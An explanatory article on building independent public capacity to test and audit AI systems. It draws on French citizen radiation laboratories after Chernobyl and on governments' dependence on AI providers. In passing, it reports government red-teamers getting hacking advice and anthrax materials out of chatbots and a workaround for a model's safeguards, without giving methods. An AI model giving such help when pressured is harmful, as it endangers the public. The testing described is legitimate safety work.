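# Public counter-capacity: building independent expertise to check the AI systems a society depends on

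## What counter-capacity is

Counter-capacity is the ability of people outside an AI provider to examine its systems, judge them and act on the result. A provider is a company that develops or supplies an AI system. The outsiders may work for a government, a university, a newspaper, a trade union or a charity. The term is not standard, and writers prefer several related ones. Ibison, in *AI and countervailing power in the UK*, writes of countervailing power, and Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, write of a counterpower. A commentary in Just Security describes a "third way" independent of both states and companies.

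AI systems already help decide who gets a loan, which applicants an employer interviews and whom a welfare office investigates for fraud. The provider of such a system knows what data went into it, which tests its staff ran and which they left out. The people affected know almost none of this, and governments often know little more. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro point out that public bodies struggle to compete with technology companies for specialists, and so come to depend on consultants, or on the AI companies themselves, at every step of making policy.

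Counter-capacity has five components: people with the right skills, access to the system, equipment, independence from the provider, and a way for findings to lead to action.

### Four terms

The word "AI" covers so many different kinds of software that using it loosely can hinder careful democratic debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes this risk. This field mostly uses four narrower terms.

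A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as translating, writing software and answering questions about medicine. A model is no longer a frontier model once clearly better ones appear.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester chooses a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the answers by a stated rule. An audit is a broader examination of a system or a company against stated criteria, using records and practices as well as tests. Someone auditing a hiring system might feed it sample applications, but would also ask who approved it, what complaints came in and how the company responded.

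Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that someone can fix the weakness. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A well-designed evaluation can estimate how often a model goes wrong on a given kind of task. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists with one successful attack, but even a hundred failed attacks do little to show that the system has none.

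### Older ideas behind the term

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that when a few big firms dominate an industry and competition is weak, the people who deal with those firms can restrain them. A powerful firm gives these people a reason to organise, so a strong employer tends to meet a strong union, and a concentrated group of manufacturers tends to meet a retail chain large enough to refuse their prices. Galbraith called this countervailing power, and he thought it sometimes needed government help to develop. Farmers and unorganised workers were too scattered to build it alone, and he counted helping them among the main domestic tasks of modern government.

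People affected by AI systems are at least as scattered as Galbraith's farmers, which is one reason to doubt that counter-capacity will appear without public money. The analogy is limited, though, because a retailer can refuse the price of soap without knowing how to make it, whereas somebody who wants to contest what an AI system does has to find out what it does, and the provider holds that information. Ibison reports on a workshop that the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, held in November 2024 to discuss eight possible sources of countervailing power over AI, from regulators and unions to investors and whistleblowers. Participants named secrecy and lack of money as obstacles common to all eight.

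The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon described a political counterpart in *La contre-démocratie* (2006). He argues that elections are only part of democratic control, and that between them citizens organise their distrust by overseeing those in power, blocking them and judging them. Oversight takes three forms: vigilance, which is sustained watching; denunciation, which makes wrongdoing public and puts reputations at stake; and evaluation, which is the competent technical assessment of what those in power have done. Counter-capacity draws on all three, but evaluation is the most expensive because it requires trained staff and instruments as well as attention.

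Of the three ideas, counter-expertise is the closest to counter-capacity. The sociologist Topçu (2022) uses the term in *From Resistance to Co-Management* for critical, alternative and mostly local knowledge that activists, concerned scientists and citizen or victim groups produce outside official science. Her evidence comes from French nuclear power, where two citizen-run laboratories have been checking the state and the industry for about forty years.

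### Two laboratories after Chernobyl

In 1974 the French government announced a plan for 170 nuclear reactors by the year 2000. The French Atomic Energy Commission, the CEA, both designed the programme and oversaw its safety. The following year, 400 researchers signed an appeal against the programme within days, and more than 4,000 within months (Topçu, 2006, *Nucléaire*). Some signatories founded GSIEN, an association of scientists that analysed official reports and published its own newsletter. It worked mostly from documents. Officials replied that its members, many of them particle physicists, were not experts on power stations.

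The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Contaminated air reached France on 29 April and covered nearly the whole country by 1 May. The SCPRI, the state's radiation protection service, directed by Pierre Pellerin, was responsible for measuring it. Paris (2009), in *Contaminations radioactives*, an atlas of the fallout made with one of the citizen laboratories, reproduces the official statements. On 29 April the SCPRI announced that anything detected in France would be a purely scientific matter. According to a circular to prefects, pharmacists and hospital departments, levels would have to be ten thousand to a hundred thousand times higher before significant public health problems began. On 6 May the agriculture ministry declared that distance had "totally spared" French territory. A day later the SCPRI estimated the average deposit at 407 becquerels per square metre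 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Only 8.5 of these came from caesium-137, which stays in soil longest because half of it remains after thirty years.

The official history of the nuclear safety regulator, ASN, concedes that the public waited 13 days to learn that the Chernobyl cloud had reached France. Italy, Germany and Greece had meanwhile taken precautions such as bringing cattle in from pasture or restricting the sale of some foods. No French official actually said that the cloud had stopped at the border, although a long-running national joke claims otherwise. Even Corinne Castanier, who wrote the atlas's opening chapter as director of the laboratory CRIIRAD, accepts this. She criticizes the official numbers and maps, and in May 1986 nobody had a rival set to compare them with.

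CRIIRAD (the Commission for Independent Research and Information on Radioactivity) formed that month in the south-east, and ACRO (the Association for the Control of Radioactivity in the West) formed later that year in Normandy. Most of the founders were teachers, doctors, shopkeepers, nurses and farmers. A few scientists joined them, including a nuclear physicist from Lyon and a biologist from Caen. Both groups declined to take a position for or against nuclear power. ACRO's laboratory opened in October 1987, according to Pigree (2005), in *Activité d'un laboratoire de mesure de la radioactivité dans l'environnement*. The laboratories ran on about half a dozen paid staff. ACRO also had about thirty active volunteers when Josset (2008) described its resources in *Surveillance de la radioactivité dans l'environnement*.

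Much of their work was patient sampling. In 1997 ACRO collected one species of brown seaweed at points along the Normandy coast and plotted its radioactivity against distance from the discharge pipe at La Hague, a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. From June 2001 to May 2002 it measured tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in a stream called the Grand Bel, at the spring and at 300 and 1,100 metres downstream. Barbey, Josset and Pigrée (2002) presented both series. A lay reader can follow the design, since radioactivity that falls steadily with distance from a pipe is evidence that the pipe is the source. CRIIRAD's largest project was a survey of soil cores from across France and neighbouring countries, done mostly in 1999 and 2000 and without public money. The activists also publicised ruthenium releases at La Hague that broke the norms, and low-level waste that operators had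 stored illegally.

Some consequences are easy to document. In 1999, thirteen years after Chernobyl, the state's own nuclear safety institute, IPSN, accepted CRIIRAD's fallout measurements for the first time. Members of both associations took seats on local information commissions and expert panels. Any laboratory that passes comparison tests and wins the regulator's approval can now have its results published alongside official ones on the national radioactivity network. IRSN's *Une plus grande transparence pour la population* (2014) describes this rule and ACRO's approval under it. Legal action achieved less. In 2001, CRIIRAD and an association of thyroid patients filed a criminal complaint over the "disinformation". Pellerin came under formal investigation in 2006, but the courts cleared him in 2012. SFRP's *Mon Tchernobyl à moi* (2021), a retrospective by a member of his old service,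 records both events with some bitterness.

The official bodies changed too. Manificat (2015) dates the replacement of the SCPRI to 1994, a new radiation protection institute to 2001 and the independent regulator ASN to 2006. The law that created ASN also gave anyone the right to get information about radiation risks directly from a plant's operator. The laboratories probably deserve some of the credit for these changes, but how much is unknown. ASN's history quotes the opinion of one consultant, Yves Marignac, that the 2006 act was the end point of a change that Chernobyl began. Topçu's 2006 article describes a wider collapse of trust in the same years, after the scandals over contaminated blood and mad cow disease.

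### Why people cannot simply check for themselves

A resident of Normandy in 1990 had two sets of figures and no way to redo either. The philosopher John Hardwig addressed the general problem in his article *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person can rationally accept someone else's well-founded belief without the training or time even to understand the reasons for it, provided she has good reason to think that the other person has done the work. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. He concluded that thinking for oneself on such matters is sometimes the less rational course.

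Hardwig leaves a practical difficulty, because experts disagree. Alvin Goldman took it up in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two rival experts:

- the arguments the two put forward, including how each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree with one of them;
- what people who assess expertise, such as those who award qualifications, think of each;
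- signs of interest or bias;
- track records.

Independent institutions help with these to very different degrees, and most with qualifications, interests and track records. Comparison tests like those ACRO has to pass show newspaper readers, even those who know no physics, that its equipment gives correct readings on known samples. Published accounts and rules on funding help readers judge bias in the same way. Somebody has to keep track records, and an institution can do so for decades. In Goldman's example, a layman cannot follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but he can see on the day whether the sky goes dark. If an AI testing body publishes dated predictions about how a system will fail, the public can likewise check them later, though a new body starts with no record.

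Agreement among experts is a harder test to use. Goldman showed that extra voices add little if they only repeat the first, so ten specialists who all rely on a company's own test report are worth not much more than one. An institution makes this test usable only if it gathers its own data. Agreement counts most when it goes against the interests of those who agree. For example, IPSN, the official institute, accepted CRIIRAD's measurements even though it had good reason to prefer the official numbers.

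The arguments themselves are the hardest evidence for an outsider to use, but Goldman accepted that a novice can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other does not. That requires a public exchange with a second party competent enough that the first must reply.

### The five components

| Component | What it consists of | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who can design a test and interpret the result | The provider's experts interpret it for everyone |
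| Access | Some way to reach the system and its records, from putting questions to a model to inspecting its internals | Outsiders see what the provider chooses to show |
| Equipment | Computing power, software, instruments and the upkeep they need | Tests stay small, or stop |
| Independence | Money, appointments and publication outside the provider's control | Readers cannot tell a clean result from a convenient one |
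| Route to action | Somebody with power who has to respond, such as a regulator, court, parliament or large customer | The finding changes nothing |

Extra strength in one component rarely makes up for a gap in another. Topçu's 2022 study describes an example at La Hague, where a controversy broke out in 1996 and 1997 over a possible excess of childhood leukaemia near the plant. The authorities convened a group of official experts and members of CRIIRAD, ACRO and GSIEN. The group had skilled people, a public mandate and a procedure that all the participants approved of, but it lacked records. Nobody had systematically monitored residents' health, and official measurements of the plant's emissions to air were inadequate. The associations' own readings filled some of the gaps, but the group could not demonstrate any causal link. Its official promoters later admitted they had known beforehand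 that it could not, and in Topçu's reading the inquiry served above all to calm people down.

Equipment also fails for mundane reasons. Between July and August 2025, the air filter at CRIIRAD's monitoring station in Valence broke seven times, and a technician had to drive out each time. CRIIRAD (2026) reports that two other stations lost their data connection that July and recorded nothing until someone came to reset them. A grant that pays for detectors but not for the technician buys very little monitoring. Skills can spread more cheaply. Hadna (2018) describes how CRIIRAD's physicists trained local activists to survey waste from old mines, and the activists' data then fed into official monitoring.

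AI differs most from the French case in access. Radioactivity leaves the plant, so ACRO could collect seaweed from a beach and test it without anyone's permission. A frontier model usually runs on its provider's computers, and the provider decides who may query it, how often and how deeply. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them.

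### Regulation, national models and AI literacy

People often propose three other things under much the same heading. All three are useful, and each can exist without counter-capacity.

Regulation provides rules and penalties, but it doesn't by itself provide people who can tell whether a company has broken the rules. HIIG's *Algorithms under scrunity*, an essay from a Berlin internet research institute, contrasts regulators, who have legal powers but are often short of technical staff, with independent "AI observatories", which have technical expertise but lack legal powers. It discusses SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud that most affected poor neighbourhoods and migrant communities. A court ruled that SyRI violated human rights, but only after the system had been used for years. The essay argues that an observatory could have documented the pattern sooner. That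 is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the court already had the law it needed and the delay was in getting a case before it.

Many governments also want technology of their own, a trend that Chatham House's *From risk to revolution* welcomes. Building a national AI model trains people and funds computers, and checkers can draw on both. But it also makes the state a provider, so citizens need a way to check the state. State ownership did not give French citizens an independent check. In 1986 the French state owned the electricity company outright and ran the research commission and the radiation service, and citizens still had only one set of numbers to rely on.

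AI literacy, meaning a general public understanding of how these systems work and where they go wrong, helps people ask good questions and read a test report, but it cannot replace testing. A job applicant who understands machine learning still cannot tell from her own rejection that a hiring system turns down more women than men, because the pattern only shows across thousands of applications she will never see.

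### The objection about expert rule

A sceptic may accept all this and still object to one group of specialists checking another. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for public questions that experts and interest groups settle among themselves. He applies it to standards bodies, data scientists, academics and professional campaigners, who share methods, standards of evidence and prospective employers. The need for qualifications keeps most other people out. He worries most that these circles will argue about whether a system is fair or accurate, and seldom about whether anyone should use AI in child protection at all.

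Topçu's history supports the objection. To be heard, CRIIRAD and ACRO had to adopt the officials' language and calibrate their instruments against official ones, and members often told her that they had no right to make a mistake. In the decade after Chernobyl, calls to abandon nuclear power almost ceased, while arguments over measurements filled the newspapers. Three associations of counter-experts had seats on the La Hague inquiry, but the Angry Mothers, the residents' group that formed in response to the controversy, had none. CRIIRAD itself came to share the suspicion. When the state's radiation institute planned a similar committee on closed uranium mines in the Limousin region, CRIIRAD refused to join because, it said, such exercises did not provide the means for a real assessment.

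The timing weakens the case somewhat. Contretemps' *Critique du nucléaire et gouvernement de l'opinion* notes that by 1982 or 1983 opinion had become so settled in favour of nuclear power that the electricity company was already wondering whether to stop polling people near its sites. The opposition had faded before either laboratory existed, so the laboratories' technical style can only be part of the reason it stayed quiet.

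The main reply is that debate needs evidence that somebody can contest. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public can challenge decisions about AI only if people can organise, power is divided, and information comes from independent sources. Consulting the public cannot replace these conditions when the company still decides what is discussed. They cite interviews in which AI practitioners described public involvement as quick consultation on narrow points, with little say over which problems a product should address. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, who favours citizens' assemblies, concedes part of the reply when he notes that assemblies need competing experts, since otherwise the experts can capture them. After the Chernobyl accident, whether to keep cows indoors in May 1986 was a political choice that weighed farmers' incomes against an uncertain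 risk to children. The French could hardly debate it while the only figures came from the service that had already declared the fallout harmless.

This answers the claim that expert checking as such shrinks public debate, but not the worry about the agenda. For that, the French record suggests a division of labour. A testing body can establish how often a fraud-detection system accuses the wrong person, and publish its method so that others can challenge it. But the wider public, with no special expertise in statistics, should decide whether a welfare office runs such a system at all. Topçu comes close to this position, judging that expert activism achieved most when open opposition, and even radical criticism, continued alongside it.

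## Taking stock of dependence on AI providers

Anyone who wants to check AI systems should first work out how much they rely on the companies that supply those systems. A government may rely on a provider for skilled people, computing power, information, or the public services that run on the provider's products. It helps to measure these kinds of dependence separately, because each weakens checking in a different way.

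### Skilled people

The usual starting point is *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced how AI specialists moved from universities to companies. About 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and nearly 70% did in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey, suggests that the shift has lasted. Its 2024 edition reports that 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, and its 2025 edition reports that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

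The 2026 edition counts 59 notable models from American institutions, according to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the same edition as showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, with an 80% decline in 2025 alone. Other countries might hire some of the people who now stay away, though these people may well prefer companies to public testing bodies there too.

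National shares are a poor guide for a single agency because it may need only a few good testers, and many good testers have no doctorate. The agency learns more by counting the people outside the supplier who could repeat the supplier's main test and explain any difference in the results. If there are none, the supplier's staff interpret the evidence about their own product.

### Computing power

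Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, and that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost rises at least eightfold in three years, and perhaps fortyfold, so a public laboratory on a fixed budget soon cannot keep up.

Dependence on AI providers matters less for testing a finished model than one might expect. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on AI models attacking a simulated company network. A full attempt cost about £65, so a small public body could afford a hundred attempts.

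Outsiders mostly lose the ability to investigate causes. Suppose a provider claims that its model refuses dangerous chemistry questions because staff removed certain documents from the training data. An outsider can test whether the model refuses, but to test the explanation she would have to train the model twice, with and without the documents, and very few organisations can pay for that at frontier scale.

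### Information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used the models after release.

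The fall may have happened partly because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a high score doesn't mean the disclosures are true.

Missing information about a model limits what a tester can conclude. If she doesn't know what was in the training data, she can't tell whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Without usage figures, a failure rate of one in ten thousand could affect ten people a year or ten an hour.

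### Public services on a few suppliers

In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, found that Amazon and Microsoft each took between 30% and 40% of what British customers spent on cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which most AI services run. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. These figures cover all customers and may differ for public services, but public bodies face the same obstacles to leaving. Tran lists what switching involves for an essential service: rewriting applications for the new provider's interface, moving large datasets, replacing the systems that handle logins and monitoring, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff.

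A list of contracts can hide how few models an agency depends on, because several suppliers may resell the same one. An agency with six contracts might depend on only two models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to trace every internal tool and customer workflow to its underlying model. It also warns about software that adopts a provider's newest model automatically.

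The main harm of lock-in is that it makes an agency less likely to act on audit findings. Suppose an auditor discovers that a system wrongly stops 2% of payments, and the agency would need eighteen months to replace it. The agency's managers then have a strong reason to dispute the 2% figure.

### Customer, promoter and overseer

Governments oversee AI companies while also buying from them and competing for their investment, so the same officials can have good reasons to want a fault found and kept quiet. On 14 February 2025, the day it gave AISI its present name, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to explore their use in public services. AISI tests Anthropic's models and is part of the department that signed the agreement.

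*Artificial Intelligence* (Hansard, 2026) records a minister's answer in June 2026 to a House of Lords question about AI and national security. The minister went straight from AISI's early access to two Anthropic models to £1.6 billion of public investment in British AI, including £500 million directly in British firms. AISI would be in a difficult position if it found a serious fault in a model that its own department wanted the public to use, though none of this shows that it has softened a result.

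The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States also has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and argues that without one, officials must stretch export controls and supply-chain-risk designations to cover AI companies. A government that needs the product for its own staff will hesitate to use such blunt tools, and a company learns little from them about what standard it should meet.

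The conflict extends further when overseers use the company's tools for their daily work. The European Commission enforces competition law against Microsoft, and its staff use Microsoft 365 for email and documents. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, ruled that this use broke data protection law. Among other faults, the Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect, or for what purposes. At the time, the Commission was investigating Microsoft for tying Teams, its meeting software, to its office products. It issued formal charges in June 2024 and accepted Microsoft's commitments in September 2025, two months after the Supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 now complied. Dependence did not stop the case, but for part of it the investigators could not fully account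 for the data Microsoft's software collected from their own institution.

An AI assistant would probably create more exposure than an email program, because staff may give it draft findings or use it to sort evidence and score test answers. A model that grades another model from the same provider may share the other's blind spots and miss the errors that a tester is looking for. Staff who rely on the assistant can also lose skill, and the provider or its government can withdraw the assistant.

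### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

A withdrawal of that kind happened in June 2026, just after Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to selected organisations that used it to find weaknesses in computer systems. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to Mythos 5, among them operators in energy, water, health and telecommunications. The countries included France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia.

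On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chips and model weights, the numerical settings a model acquires in training.

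The government's reasons for acting are still disputed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responds in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a rival explanation from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

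Outsiders could not settle the question because the directive was not public. Even the US government's position was weaker than it looked. Government testers had helped probe Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's statement, but the report that prompted officials to act came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

Allied governments learned of the ban when everyone else did. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models". At the G7 summit in France the following week, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off access overnight. Delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status for countries and firms but reached no agreement. Clubic adds that Washington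 would define the status and could revoke it.

Britain's role is unclear. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government lobbied for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". But Starmer's spokesman gave Politico a denial, according to the Russian news item *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (vc.ru).

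The ban ended in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government issues the directive, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
| 23 June | Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access, goes to court |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff |
| 30 June | The department lifts the directive |
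| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide with tighter safeguards |

SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, which reports the Legion case, notes that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations even after Fable returned. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the directive had shut out cyber defenders in partner countries along with everyone else. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

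Fable was unavailable for nineteen days. The immediate damage was probably modest, since customers could switch to older Claude models or to rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped partway through a task but give no total for the losses. They consider the security risk a future one, because basic failings still account for most successful break-ins.

More importantly, the episode showed that an ordinary commercial subscription gave countries without a frontier developer no notice and usually no remedy, since the provider was obeying the law. Being an American ally did not help at first. A foreign laboratory halfway through testing Fable 5 on 12 June would have had to stop, and nobody could have repeated its results until July.

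Alternatives to the leading American AI companies exist, but they are weaker. France's leading AI company, Mistral, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion, which Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7* puts at roughly one-fortieth of Anthropic's. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap.

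The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says some countries may turn to Chinese suppliers. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States long kept the ability to deny access to its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

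### Whether dependence buys influence

Some people see an advantage in being close to a foreign provider, because a valued partner may hear about new models early and persuade the company to fix faults before release. AISI offers the best evidence for this view. The minister told the Lords that AISI was among the very few to have both Anthropic models before their release, and Anthropic's statement also names AISI among the testers. Tran accepts a general version of the argument, that foreign research and shared facilities can strengthen a country's own abilities if knowledge flows both ways and the country keeps usable alternatives.

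The early knowledge was real, but I doubt that is the right word for what dependence earned.

Many countries rely on American models as heavily as Britain does but never see them before release. Britain's AISI had testing skills to offer in return for early access, and a company benefits when skilled testers find the faults in its models first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

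It is harder to find evidence that early access gives Britain influence. AISI's weeks of testing did not spare British users on 12 June, and in September the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. However, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director saying that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Early access is worth having, but a country that has it should count it among the things a foreign government can interrupt.

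### A dependence register

Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest AI models. A single agency can do a smaller assessment of this kind on one page.

Take an invented benefits agency that pays disability and housing support to 300,000 people. Its register might look like this:

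| System | Supplier and what lies underneath | Who can inspect it | Time to replace | Who could judge a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud risk score | Consultancy; own statistical model on cloud B | The consultancy; the agency sees only scores | 14 months (supplier's estimate) | Nobody inside; a university statistics group could |
| Letter drafting | Software firm; frontier model A | Model A's provider; the agency can test outputs | 3 weeks (tested in March) | Senior caseworkers, comparing 200 letters blind |
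| Public chatbot | Telecoms company; frontier model A | Model A's provider; the agency can test outputs | 4 months (staff estimate) | Call-centre supervisors for accuracy; nobody for security |
| Medical document reader | Cloud B's own model | Cloud B; the agency can test outputs | 9 months (staff estimate) | Two analysts with 1,000 documents they have already checked |
| Payment calculation | Agency's own software on cloud B | The agency's engineers, in full | 2 years to leave cloud B | The agency's engineers |

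The letters and the chatbot come from different companies, but both would stop if model A became unavailable. The other three systems share a cloud. Even the shortest exit time in the table, three weeks for the letters, is longer than the nineteen days Fable was unavailable, so caseworkers would have had to write every letter by hand for that whole period.

The notes in brackets matter as much as the numbers. Tran treats a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as good evidence that an organisation could leave a supplier, and a list of other vendors or a right to end the contract as weaker evidence. By that standard, the agency knows its exit time for one system out of five. Its figure for the fraud score comes from that system's supplier, which would lose the business if the agency left.

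Tran also proposes five conditions for an institution that can correct its course. It must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it to other institutions, protect people who raise serious challenges, give somebody the authority to order a correction, and keep a workable alternative. These conditions are a theoretical proposal drawn from earlier research, not a validated scale, but they suggest good questions to ask about a row in the register.

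Suppose caseworkers notice that the fraud score keeps flagging people who have moved house twice in a year, some of whom have fled violent partners. The caseworkers discuss the pattern among themselves, but nobody writes it down, so the knowledge will be lost when they leave. The contract managers, who work in another office, have never heard of it. Most caseworkers are on temporary contracts and have no protected way to complain. The operations director can suspend the score, but investigators would then have no agreed way to choose cases the next morning.

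The agency meets one of the five conditions. It resembles the hospital in one of Tran's hypothetical cases, where a committee can suspend a system but has no safe replacement. In the companion case, the hospital could easily change systems, but nobody has to consider a well-founded complaint.

The agency could close several of its gaps with few resources. It could start a shared log of suspected errors, require a written reply to each entry within a month, and let staff report errors to someone outside their line of management. As a fallback, investigators could spend one week choosing cases at random. That would also show how often the score does better than chance, which the agency cannot currently tell.

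Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) recommends reviewing contract clauses on export control, suspension, termination and force majeure (which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance). Better clauses can settle who bears the cost of a shutdown, but they won't keep letters going out to claimants during one.

All this takes money. Tran concedes that spare skills, test migrations and fallbacks can reduce efficiency in the short term, and that no organisation can remove every dependence. The agency should spend first on the fraud score, because nobody inside can inspect it or judge a replacement. Moving the payment calculation off cloud B would take longer, but the agency's engineers can inspect that software and judge a replacement for it. Someone who neither sells nor sponsors the systems should keep the register.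 Once a year, that person should have staff work for a day without one of the systems to test the estimates.

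## Choosing which institutions hold the expertise

The invented benefits agency employs nobody who can inspect its fraud score, but other people in the country may be able to. Their employer determines which systems they may examine, whether a company has to answer them, and who can end their work. Such people mostly work in government testing institutes, technical units that serve regulators, public audit offices, advisory offices attached to legislatures, universities and non-profit evaluators. Private audit firms want to do some of this work, and researchers disagree about how much they should get.

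### A government testing institute: AISI

A New York Times profile, which The Indian Express carried in May 2026, traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

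AISI is a research directorate inside the government's science department. Its mission is to "minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, according to Find Tender's procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Its staff study whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, whether safeguards hold under attack, whether models behave as their developers intend, and how far chatbots can shift people's opinions.

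When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, the science department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (DSIT, 2025). That leaves other institutions to deal with problems such as a fraud score that keeps flagging people who have fled violent partners. The mandate does cover foreign models. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that AISI would test models wherever they came from, open or closed (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

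AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to the New York Times profile. Other testers sent a model thousands of automated prompts until it listed the materials for making anthrax. AISI passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the fault. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model only six days after the company announced it in April 2026.

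AISI's findings also reach the prime minister. At the end of November 2026 its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee. In that part, the directors warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they called this "highly uncertain". On the same occasion, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement in 2027. The letter's influence is hard to isolate because he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records.

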